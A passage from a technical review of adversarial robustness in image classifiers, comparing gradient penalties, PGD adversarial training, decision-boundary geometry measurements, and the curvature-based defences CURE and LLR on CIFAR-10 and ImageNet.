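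The same paper found that the model's gradient tended to be much larger at adversarial examples than at ordinary images. On one CIFAR-10 network, the size of the gradient exceeded a chosen threshold for 6% of clean images but for 96% of images altered by PGD. Jakubovitz and Giryes saw a smaller difference on MNIST. Their penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm at clean images from 0.14 to 0.03, but the norm was 75% higher at the DeepFool versions of those images, compared with 34% higher in the undefended network. The larger increase may be partly because DeepFool had to change the images more.

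Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on the test set than on the training set. They suggest that networks may return to roughly their initial gradients away from the training data. They found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

Jakubovitz and Giryes tried applying the penalty at perturbed images and at points where the Jacobian norm was largest, but got their best results with the original images. They had no explanation for this.

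Finlay and Oberman's finite difference also evaluates the network slightly beyond the training image, which they argue discourages curvature as well. In their ℓ2 experiments, the estimated error of the linear approximation at a distance of 1 fell from 3.13 to 0.05, about the same as with PGD training. They don't compare this with a network trained using exact double backpropagation, so the improvement may come from the penalty itself rather than the finite difference. The step h had a Euclidean length of only 0.01, while a full ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a length of 1.74, about 170 times as long.

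## Adversarial training with a multi-step attack

In adversarial training, an attack looks for the worst version of each training image within the perturbation budget, and the network trains on the version it finds, with the correct label. A gradient penalty, by contrast, measures the slope only at the original image. Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack, and their method is still the usual baseline for new defences.

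### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues want weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min_θ E [ max_δ ℓ(x + δ; θ) ], with δ inside the budget

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. Statisticians have worked with objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's papers of the 1930s and 1940s.

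This objective is attractive because if the worst loss for an image is below log 2, no change within the budget can cause an error. But training uses the loss that PGD reaches, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a training loss below log 2 does not rule out errors from changes that PGD missed.

The gradient penalty and FGSM training solve the same problem more roughly, because both rely on the slope at the training image. PGD training also responds to curvature along the attack's path, so a network cannot satisfy the objective by being flat only at the training image.

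### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, with seven attack steps of size 2. For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

1. It adds a random change of up to 8 to every pixel value.
2. It takes the seven PGD steps from there, with the weights fixed throughout.
3. It treats the final images as ordinary training data, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and updates the weights.

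The network never trains on the clean images. Mądry and colleagues say that restarting the attack several times within a batch does not help, because each image gets a new random start the next time it appears.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. A seven-step attack therefore requires eight forward-backward passes per update, where ordinary training requires one. The measured slowdown can be smaller. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 runs, PGD training took between five and six times as long as ordinary training. Most of the extra computation comes from the number of attack steps, which explains the later interest in single-step versions.

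### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. As a shortcut, the last step of the loop treats the perturbation as a constant, which avoids computing the second derivatives that double backpropagation needs.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the worst loss within the budget. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains it, then

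∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ ℓ(x + δ*; θ)

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary weight gradient at the worst perturbation. Shifting δ slightly away from a maximum gives the attacker no first-order increase in loss, so any first-order change in φ comes from the change in the weights.

The theorem requires the loss to have a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and the perturbation to be the one that maximizes the loss. Neither condition holds in practice. Rectified linear units and max-pooling layers create points where the gradient is discontinuous, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training will never land exactly on one. PGD also finds only local maxima. They respond that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least lowers the worst loss within that region.

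*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that even the version of the theorem that allows for creases needs at least one truly optimal perturbation. It gives an example in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a weight gradient of zero, which stalls training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its results in practice.

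Even with a perfect attack, another problem remains, because several perturbations may tie for the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the weight gradient at any one of these perturbations lowers the worst loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst loss, however small the learning rate.

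This can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their losses have weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −3). A small step of −t(1, 2) changes the first loss by −5t and the second by +5t, so the worst loss, which is the larger of the two, goes up. A step of −t(1, 0) would have lowered both by t. The proof of the corollary shows that the worst loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and concludes that it falls when they move the other way. This follows for a smooth function but not for the maximum of several functions.

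Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as finding several adversarial versions of each image, then moving the network's weights against the best weighted average of the versions' weight gradients. In the example, 60% of the first gradient and 40% of the second gives exactly (1, 0). On CIFAR-10, the corrected method gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training did better on networks that combine rectified linear units with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

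The flaw does little harm, perhaps because exact ties are probably rare and each update averages over many images. Near-ties are common, though. Mądry and colleagues found that the maxima around each image had similar loss values but lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other, so a step of ordinary size against one could leave another as the new worst case. The best argument for the method is therefore the empirical result that, in their runs, the loss on freshly computed PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

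### The original results

Mądry and colleagues trained a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide. The table gives both networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack.

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
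| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by eight points. The networks trained on FGSM examples had learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, so they classified those images better than clean ones but got everything wrong under PGD.

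The PGD-trained network did not show the usual signs of gradient masking. The multi-step attack lowered its accuracy more than the single-step one, and attacks that used its own gradients lowered it more than attacks transferred from other networks. Its accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made for a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those made for a network trained on clean images. AutoAttack later reduced its robust accuracy only to 44%. However, increasing the number of attack steps from seven to 20 lowered accuracy by four points, so the attack used in training was not finding the worst perturbations.

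Network size mattered a good deal. Widening the network raised clean accuracy by eight points under PGD training, compared with 2.5 points under ordinary training. Robust accuracy under PGD training rose by only two points. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues tried on MNIST could learn the task from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same digit for every image.

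A larger MNIST network reached 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts and a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. It was still small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights, and they found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters acted as a brightness threshold, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain value. If a pixel is darker than the threshold by more than the budget, no allowed change to it can affect the filter's output.

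This is literal flatness, but it was not enough to make the network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand and trained it without adversarial examples, PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholds also make some measurements doubtful. The paper reports that the MNIST network stays quite accurate against ℓ2 changes of length 4.5, but PGD gets a zero gradient from every pixel below the threshold, including pixels that a large ℓ2 change could push over it. An attack that doesn't use gradients would test that claim better.

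### Measuring where the boundary lies

Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to have more complicated decision boundaries. Their sketch shows points that a straight line can separate. Once each point becomes a square representing its perturbation budget, a straight line no longer works and the boundary has to wind between the squares. The benefit of larger networks fits this expectation, but neither the sketch nor the accuracy figures measure the shape of a boundary.

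Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) did measure it in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two image networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10. The adversarial training used perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. They measured distances on 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

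For each image, a search program looks for the shortest change that causes an error, by solving

minimise 1/ℓ(x + δ) + c‖δ‖₂

subject to the conditions that the network misclassifies x + δ and that all pixel values stay between 0 and 1. The first term favours a high loss and the second a short change, and the program adjusts c as it goes. Once it has found a direction, it repeats the search with the added condition that the next one must be at right angles to all those already found. Paiton and colleagues stopped after 50 directions per image. The search can miss nearer errors, so each distance is an upper bound.

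Enforcing the pixel limits during the search matters because clipping pixel values afterwards can change the vectors' directions. Earlier studies chose perpendicular directions first and then clipped. When Paiton and colleagues checked two such procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still exactly perpendicular.

The table shows, for ResNet-50, how many of the 100 images had no decision boundary within a given ℓ2 distance, in the nearest direction found and in the tenth. The counts are converted from the paper's accuracies.

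| Distance | Ordinary, nearest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, nearest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The typical distance to the nearest error was a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. For each of the 100 images, a change of length 0.5 was enough to cause an error in the ordinary network in at least ten perpendicular directions.

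The ten perpendicular directions could still lead to ten narrow regions of error, with correctly classified inputs between them. To test this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image and searched along each mixture for the boundary. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they mixed in more directions, with most of the growth in the first few. The errors around an image therefore seem to form a broad region that lies close to it in many directions. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated pockets, and it helps explain why PGD finds so many separate maxima from random starts.

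The measurements probably underestimate the distance to the boundary somewhat. Paiton and colleagues left out any boundary point that would need impossible pixel values, and these points are likely to be farther away on average. In some cases they kept as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

### Measuring how the boundary bends

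The boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class j is where the logit difference F(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x) equals zero. At any point on it, the gradient ∇F is at right angles to the boundary. The shape operator is a matrix that describes how this perpendicular direction turns as the point moves along the boundary. On a flat sheet it doesn't turn. On a sphere of radius r, it turns at a rate of 1/r in every direction. For a direction u of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

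−uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖

where H is the Hessian of F. The eigenvalues of the shape operator are called the principal curvatures. On CIFAR-10, each boundary point has 3,071 of them, one fewer than the number of pixel values, and their average is the mean curvature.

The curvature is positive if the boundary curves around the input, as if the input were inside a ball, and negative if it curves away, as if the input were outside the ball. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this curvature, so a network can't reduce it just by becoming more confident, as it can with loss curvature.

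Rectified linear units have no useful second derivatives, so Paiton and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a smoother activation function, ELU, which had little effect on accuracy. They measured curvature for 50 of the images, in ten directions per image.

They also argue that earlier researchers used faulty formulas, and they tested those formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. A formula from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, which leaves out a normalisation, was often wrong by orders of magnitude. The case against a formula that Ben Poole and colleagues used in 2016 is weaker. That formula's average errors are exactly what one extra zero in a list of otherwise correct curvatures would produce, and one extra zero would hardly matter among 3,072 values. Spheres are also an easy test, because they curve equally in every direction.

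Both kinds of network had positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point, so the boundaries were saddle-shaped. In the ordinary network, the mean curvature tended to be negative near the images. Adversarial training brought the curvatures closer to zero. It flattened the boundary more near the images than between pairs of test images. The difference between the networks was larger in the directions that the search had found than in random ones.

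Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than architecture or test accuracy. The two ordinarily trained networks had boundaries at similar distances. The adversarially trained WideResNet had more distant boundaries than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, as its higher robustness would suggest, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. The evidence is convincing for the networks they tested, but both architectures belong to the same family, and the curvature check on the larger one covered only ten images with eight directions each.

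In a linear classifier with ten classes, the boundaries around any input are at most nine flat sheets. Ignoring pixel limits, the search would use up one dimension for each direction it found, and after nine it would find no more errors. It found 50 directions for every image in both the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so even the robust network's boundary, though straighter, must bend or fold a good deal at larger distances.

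Mądry and colleagues may still be partly right, because a boundary can be nearly straight where it passes closest to each image but have a more complicated layout overall. Adversarial training made the wrong classes near an image more varied for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and for six in the WideResNet, which hints at such a layout.

### Boundaries that curl in and boundaries that bend away

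In an earlier paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) attributed to boundaries that curve towards the input the fact that adding the same small change to most natural images can make a network misclassify them. Suppose the nearest boundary lies straight ahead of an input at distance 1. A sideways step never reaches the boundary if it is flat, but a long enough one does if the boundary curves in around the input, and the stronger the curvature, the shorter the step needed.

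They first considered flat boundaries. If the perpendiculars to the boundaries near different images all lie close to a shared space of m dimensions, then a universal change of length about √m exists. In deep networks m turned out to be too large for this to explain how small the observed changes are. They then proved that, if the boundary has a positive curvature of at least κ along most directions in a shared m-dimensional space, a universal change exists of length roughly

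1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

With κ = 0.25 and m = 100, this is 2.4 times the distance to the nearest boundary. Random noise would need a length that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values (about 55 for CIFAR-10). They report that deep networks do have such shared directions of positive curvature.

The tendency towards negative curvature in Paiton and colleagues' ordinary networks is compatible with the other paper's finding, because the two papers examine different directions. A universal change relies on directions that many images share, while Paiton and colleagues looked for the nearest errors of each image separately. An average over 3,071 curvatures can be negative even if a few dozen shared directions curve the other way, and Paiton and colleagues did find some positive curvature at every boundary point. Their result does count against the broader idea that ordinary networks are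 fragile because their boundaries generally curve around the inputs.

The choice of boundary points also affects the sign of the average curvature. At the boundary point nearest to an input, positive curvature cannot exceed 1 divided by its distance from the input, because otherwise another part of the boundary would be nearer, but negative curvature has no such limit. Sampling the nearest points therefore biases the average towards negative values.

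The same limit complicates the link between straightness and robustness. A boundary can have a positive curvature of up to 10 at a distance of 0.1, but only up to 1.25 at a distance of 0.8. Any method that pushes the boundary away from the images must therefore also remove the strongest positive curvature at the nearest points, even if straightening doesn't itself improve robustness. That can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial training reduced negative curvature too.

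The study also covers only 32 × 32 images and handwritten digits, with one training run per CIFAR-10 network. Paiton and colleagues justify the single runs by noting that five repeated runs on MNIST varied little. The MNIST results were broadly similar, but the search worked less well there and found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

The bigger problem for the case for flatness is that every comparison is between ordinary training and adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away from the data and straightens it at the same time. Adversarial training also lowers the curvature of the loss. These measurements can't show whether the straightening causes any of the robustness. A better test is to reduce curvature without training on adversarial examples and then attack the network.

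## Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tested whether adversarially trained networks are robust because their loss has lower curvature. If so, lowering the curvature another way should also make a network robust. They measured how much adversarial training reduces the curvature, designed a penalty that imitates the reduction, and attacked the networks they trained with this penalty. They named the method CURE, for curvature regularisation.

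### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then fine-tuned them on adversarial examples made with DeepFool. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They preferred this to adversarial training from scratch because it leaves fewer other differences between the original and fine-tuned networks.

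For each network they computed a curvature profile, which is the sorted list of eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Building the full matrix would be too expensive, so they multiplied it by chosen vectors z, using the difference between two gradients:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

They kept the step h finite so that it could pick up changes in the logits' gradient from one linear piece of a rectified linear network to the next. An infinitesimal step would miss these changes because the logits' second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

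Averaged over 100 test images, the profile of the original network had a few large eigenvalues and thousands close to zero. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller. The paper presents the profiles as plots, but *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) gives numbers for a similar comparison on CIFAR-100. The size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue averaged about 6,060 in a normally trained ResNet-18 and about 500 in one trained on small adversarial perturbations.

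Lower curvature also narrows the gap between weak and strong attacks. With a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is almost linear, the gradient at the image is already close to the direction that increases the loss most, so PGD's extra steps add little.

### A bound on the smallest fooling change

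To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analyse a two-class classifier whose loss is exactly quadratic near the input x. The classifier makes an error once the loss passes log 2. Write c for the gap log 2 − ℓ(x), g for the gradient, ν for the Hessian's largest eigenvalue (assumed not to be negative) and u for the matching eigenvector of length 1. The smallest fooling change r*, in the ℓ2 norm, then satisfies

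(‖g‖/ν) [√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1] ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) [√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1]

The lower bound assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the steepest slope and the strongest curvature lie in the same direction. A change of length α then raises the loss by ‖g‖α + ½να², and the bound is the α at which this reaches c. For the upper bound, the attacker moves along u, which raises the loss by |g·u|α + ½να². Once this reaches c, the change fools the classifier, and the smallest change that does so can't be longer.

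Suppose the gradient norm and the loss gap are both 1. With no curvature, the lower bound is 1. At a curvature of 4, the bound falls to 0.5, because a step of that length adds 0.5 to the loss through the slope and 0.5 through the curvature. The bound halves again, to 0.25, at a curvature of 24.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment, |g·u|/‖g‖, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Putting those averages into the formula gives:

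| Largest curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound at alignment 0.43 | Upper bound at alignment 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Within the quadratic model the bounds are usually close together, but the model itself is less reliable. For the linear classifier discussed at the start, both bounds put the boundary at a distance of 2.34, reasonably close to the true distance of 2. Making the weights ten times as large doesn't move the boundary, but the formula then puts it about 2,600 away.

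*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) proves a bound that depends on the Hessian throughout a region around the input, rather than at one point. It uses the Hessian of the margin between class scores, so individual scores can curve strongly as long as they curve in the same way.

The bound also applies with the slope and the loss gap held fixed while the curvature varies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state this, but penalising curvature during training does not necessarily keep the slope fixed.

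### From the Hessian to two gradients

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian H, which equals the squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F² and penalises positive and negative curvature alike. This sum is the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z, so a training program could estimate it without building H. However, each vector needs a separate backward pass, and because only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, a few random directions would mostly miss them.

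Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore use a single direction in which they expect strong curvature. Earlier studies had found that the loss curves strongly along its gradient, and the alignment figures agree. Since they wanted robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, they chose the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², where z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

The penalty's weight includes the factor 1/h² and was set to 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a wider network. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

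CURE steps in the same direction as FGSM, but it penalises the difference between the gradients at the start and end of the step, without training the network to classify the image at the end. This makes CURE a test of the curvature explanation, because training on FGSM examples with the correct labels had left Mądry and colleagues' networks with no robustness to PGD.

Fine-tuning again started from normally trained networks and ran for 20 epochs, with the step size h rising to 1.5 over the first five. It is unclear which pixel scale h refers to. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would change each value by less than 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would change each value by the equivalent of about seven of the 255 levels. That is nearly the whole perturbation budget, and it fits better with the stated aim of measuring the gradient's larger-scale changes.

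A penalty on one direction could in principle shift the curvature to others. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the full Frobenius norm from 100 random directions per image and found that it also fell during fine-tuning. The final curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

### How robust CURE made the networks

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 and 20-step PGD. The adversarial training results are the ones Mądry and colleagues published.

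| Training method | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-28x10 | PGD, ResNet-18 | PGD, WideResNet-28x10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CURE | 81.2 | 83.1 | 36.3 | 41.4 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

CURE took the networks from no robustness to within 7.4 points of adversarial training on ResNet-18 and 4.4 points on the wide network. On SVHN, under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 12/255, it reached 28.4% accuracy, against 33% for adversarial training and 0.9% for normal training.

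A method that smooths the loss near the images needs to be checked for gradient masking, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran two checks on the wide network. Raising the number of PGD steps to 40 and then 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also used SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs instead of computing them directly. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so the attack was weaker than PGD, as expected if the gradients are informative. The two attacks reached similar losses on all but a few of 1,000 test images.

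A later re-test supports CURE's robustness claims. Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 38.50% for CURE's wide network and 33.70% for its ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the original claims. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost 3.0 points in the same study. CURE's robustness is therefore about as genuine as that of adversarial training, but lower. On the wide networks, CURE trails by 5.5 points in robust accuracy and four points in clean accuracy.

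Part of that gap comes from differences in the training recipe. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) reimplemented both methods with the same architecture, smooth activation function and learning-rate schedule. Under their strongest attack, CURE scored 45.43% and adversarial training 48.79%, a gap of 3.4 points. The originally published networks had scored 37.57% and 44.54%, a gap of 7.0 points.

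Whether CURE trains faster than adversarial training also depends on the recipe. Its penalty takes two backward passes, whereas a strong attack takes around ten, and fine-tuning needs only 20 epochs. But Srinivas and colleagues timed CURE at about 500 seconds per epoch, the same as adversarial training with three PGD steps and five times as long as normal training. Most of the reduction in training time comes from the short fine-tuning and from replacing a long attack.

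### Penalising departures from a straight line

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested two reasons for the remaining gap. They might have chosen poor values for the step and the penalty weight, or adversarial training might control higher-order changes in the loss that a second-order penalty misses. Qin and colleagues designed a method that covers those changes as well. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) penalises any departure of the loss from a straight-line prediction, anywhere within the budget. For an image x, their measure of the departure is

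γ(ε, x) = max_δ |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, with δ inside the budget

They developed the idea after measuring γ in networks they had trained on PGD examples generated with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the networks had no robustness to a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

The measure leads to a simple bound. For any δ within the budget,

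|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

This bound follows from the triangle inequality and doesn't assume that the loss is quadratic. It would prove an image safe if we could compute γ exactly, but a search for the largest departure can fail to find it, just as an attack can fail to find an error.

LLR minimises

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ·∇ℓ(x)|

where λ and μ are weights and δ is the change at which the search found the largest departure. For each batch, the training program does the following:

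1. It picks a random starting change within the budget for every image.
2. It takes several gradient steps that increase the departure from the linear prediction, and projects the result back into the budget after each one.
3. It computes the departure and the slope term at the final change, adds them to the ordinary loss, and updates the network's weights.

The slope term is there because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep. Yet Qin and colleagues also show that, for the cross-entropy loss, a small γ limits the slope on its own. If p is the probability of the correct class, then

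|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ(ε, x)/p)

apart from an error term that is small when a particular quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. Suppose that p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, and ignore the error term. The slope can then add at most 0.47 to the loss. Starting from 0.105, the loss can rise to at most 0.105 + 0.47 + 0.1, or about 0.68, just under the 0.69 that an error requires.

LLR's search needs fewer steps than adversarial training because the network gains less by making the search fail. A network trained on a weak attack can lower its loss by making the surface so rough that the attack fails, but LLR searches for that roughness and penalises it. With only two steps and no slope term, LLR reached 44.50% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training scored 0%. With one step, LLR scored just 1.60%. A later section covers linearity penalties designed for single-step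 training.

### LLR's results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-8 with each method and attacked all 10,000 test images with a budget of 8/255. Their untargeted attack raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one. Their multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts.

| Training method | Clean (%) | 20-step sign attack (%) | Untargeted (%) | Multi-targeted (%) |
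|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the two weaker attacks but falls behind LLR under the strongest. Its accuracy drops by five points between the untargeted and multi-targeted attacks, while LLR's drops by less than two. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard adversarial training may cause slight gradient masking.

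A deeper network, WideResNet-40-8, reached 52.81% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack when trained with LLR and 49.79% with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% for the LLR network using AutoAttack. It was the only one of their 49 deterministic models whose published figure AutoAttack did not lower, largely because Qin and colleagues had already tested it with an unusually compute-intensive attack.

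LLR's lead in accuracy over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 doesn't seem to have lasted. In the same re-tests, a network that Leslie Rice and colleagues trained adversarially, stopping early to prevent overfitting, scored 53.42%. That network was wider than the LLR one, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 models to withstand perturbations of up to 4/255, using either LLR with two search steps or adversarial training with 30 attack steps. LLR was more accurate on clean images (72.7% against 69.2%) and under the untargeted attack (47.0% against 39.7%). LLR training took seven hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training.

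The gap of 7.3 points is too large to be sampling error, even though they tested only 1,000 images. A bigger concern is that they left out the multi-targeted attack, which lowered accuracy most on CIFAR-10 but would have taken days to run on all 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein did not re-test this network, but the one ImageNet network they did test at 4/255 scored almost six points less than its developers had claimed, so 47.0% is probably a few points too high.

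With a budget of 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, while adversarial training kept 64.1%. LLR's robust accuracy was 6.1%, no better than adversarial training's. Qin and colleagues argue that changes this large are no longer imperceptible. In one example, the attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint objects to the white background.

### Is it the curvature or the slope?

With CURE, a network can gain most of the robustness of adversarial training without being trained to classify adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is the main cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces, not a by-product. That conclusion follows only if CURE changes little besides the curvature, but measurements by Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it changes the slope just as much.

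They define normalised curvature as the size of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue divided by the gradient norm. Multiplying a function by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so it separates how much a surface bends from how steep it is. They also design low-curvature networks, which reduce the ratio through the architecture instead of a penalty at each image. These networks use a smooth activation function whose sharpness is trainable and penalised, and layers that can stretch their input only by a limited amount. The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

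| Training method | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | PGD, 0.1 (%) | PGD, 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

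The low-curvature network and the CURE network have similar Hessian norms, but CURE's gradient is less than half as large, and CURE is more than 20 points more robust at both budgets. Cutting the Hessian norm to a fifth of its normal value while leaving the gradient large improved robustness by only about two points. CURE also performs almost exactly like a network trained with a plain gradient penalty, which has the same average gradient norm.

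Curvature still matters once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. A larger gain at the larger budget is expected, because the slope's contribution to the loss grows in proportion to the budget, while the curvature's grows with its square. These budgets are small (the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5), so curvature may matter more in the standard tests. The results come from PGD, not AutoAttack.

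There is a mathematical reason why a curvature penalty flattens the slope. For a two-class network with logit z and probability p for the correct class, the Hessian of the loss is

∇²ℓ = p(1 − p) ∇z ∇zᵀ − (1 − p) ∇²z

The first term depends only on the slope of the logit, so it is present even in a linear classifier, whose logit doesn't bend. Any penalty on ∇²ℓ therefore discourages steep logits unless the network is so confident that the factors vanish. Srinivas and colleagues offer a version of this as a likely explanation for why their gradient penalty lowered the curvature. It may also explain why the gradient aligned so well with the direction of strongest curvature after adversarial fine-tuning, since the two directions are identical if the first term dominates.

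The remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training is weak evidence against the curvature explanation. The gap shrank when Qin and colleagues trained both methods with the same setup, and LLR, which measures the loss across the whole perturbation budget, closed it. This fits the suggestion that CURE misses higher-order changes in the loss.

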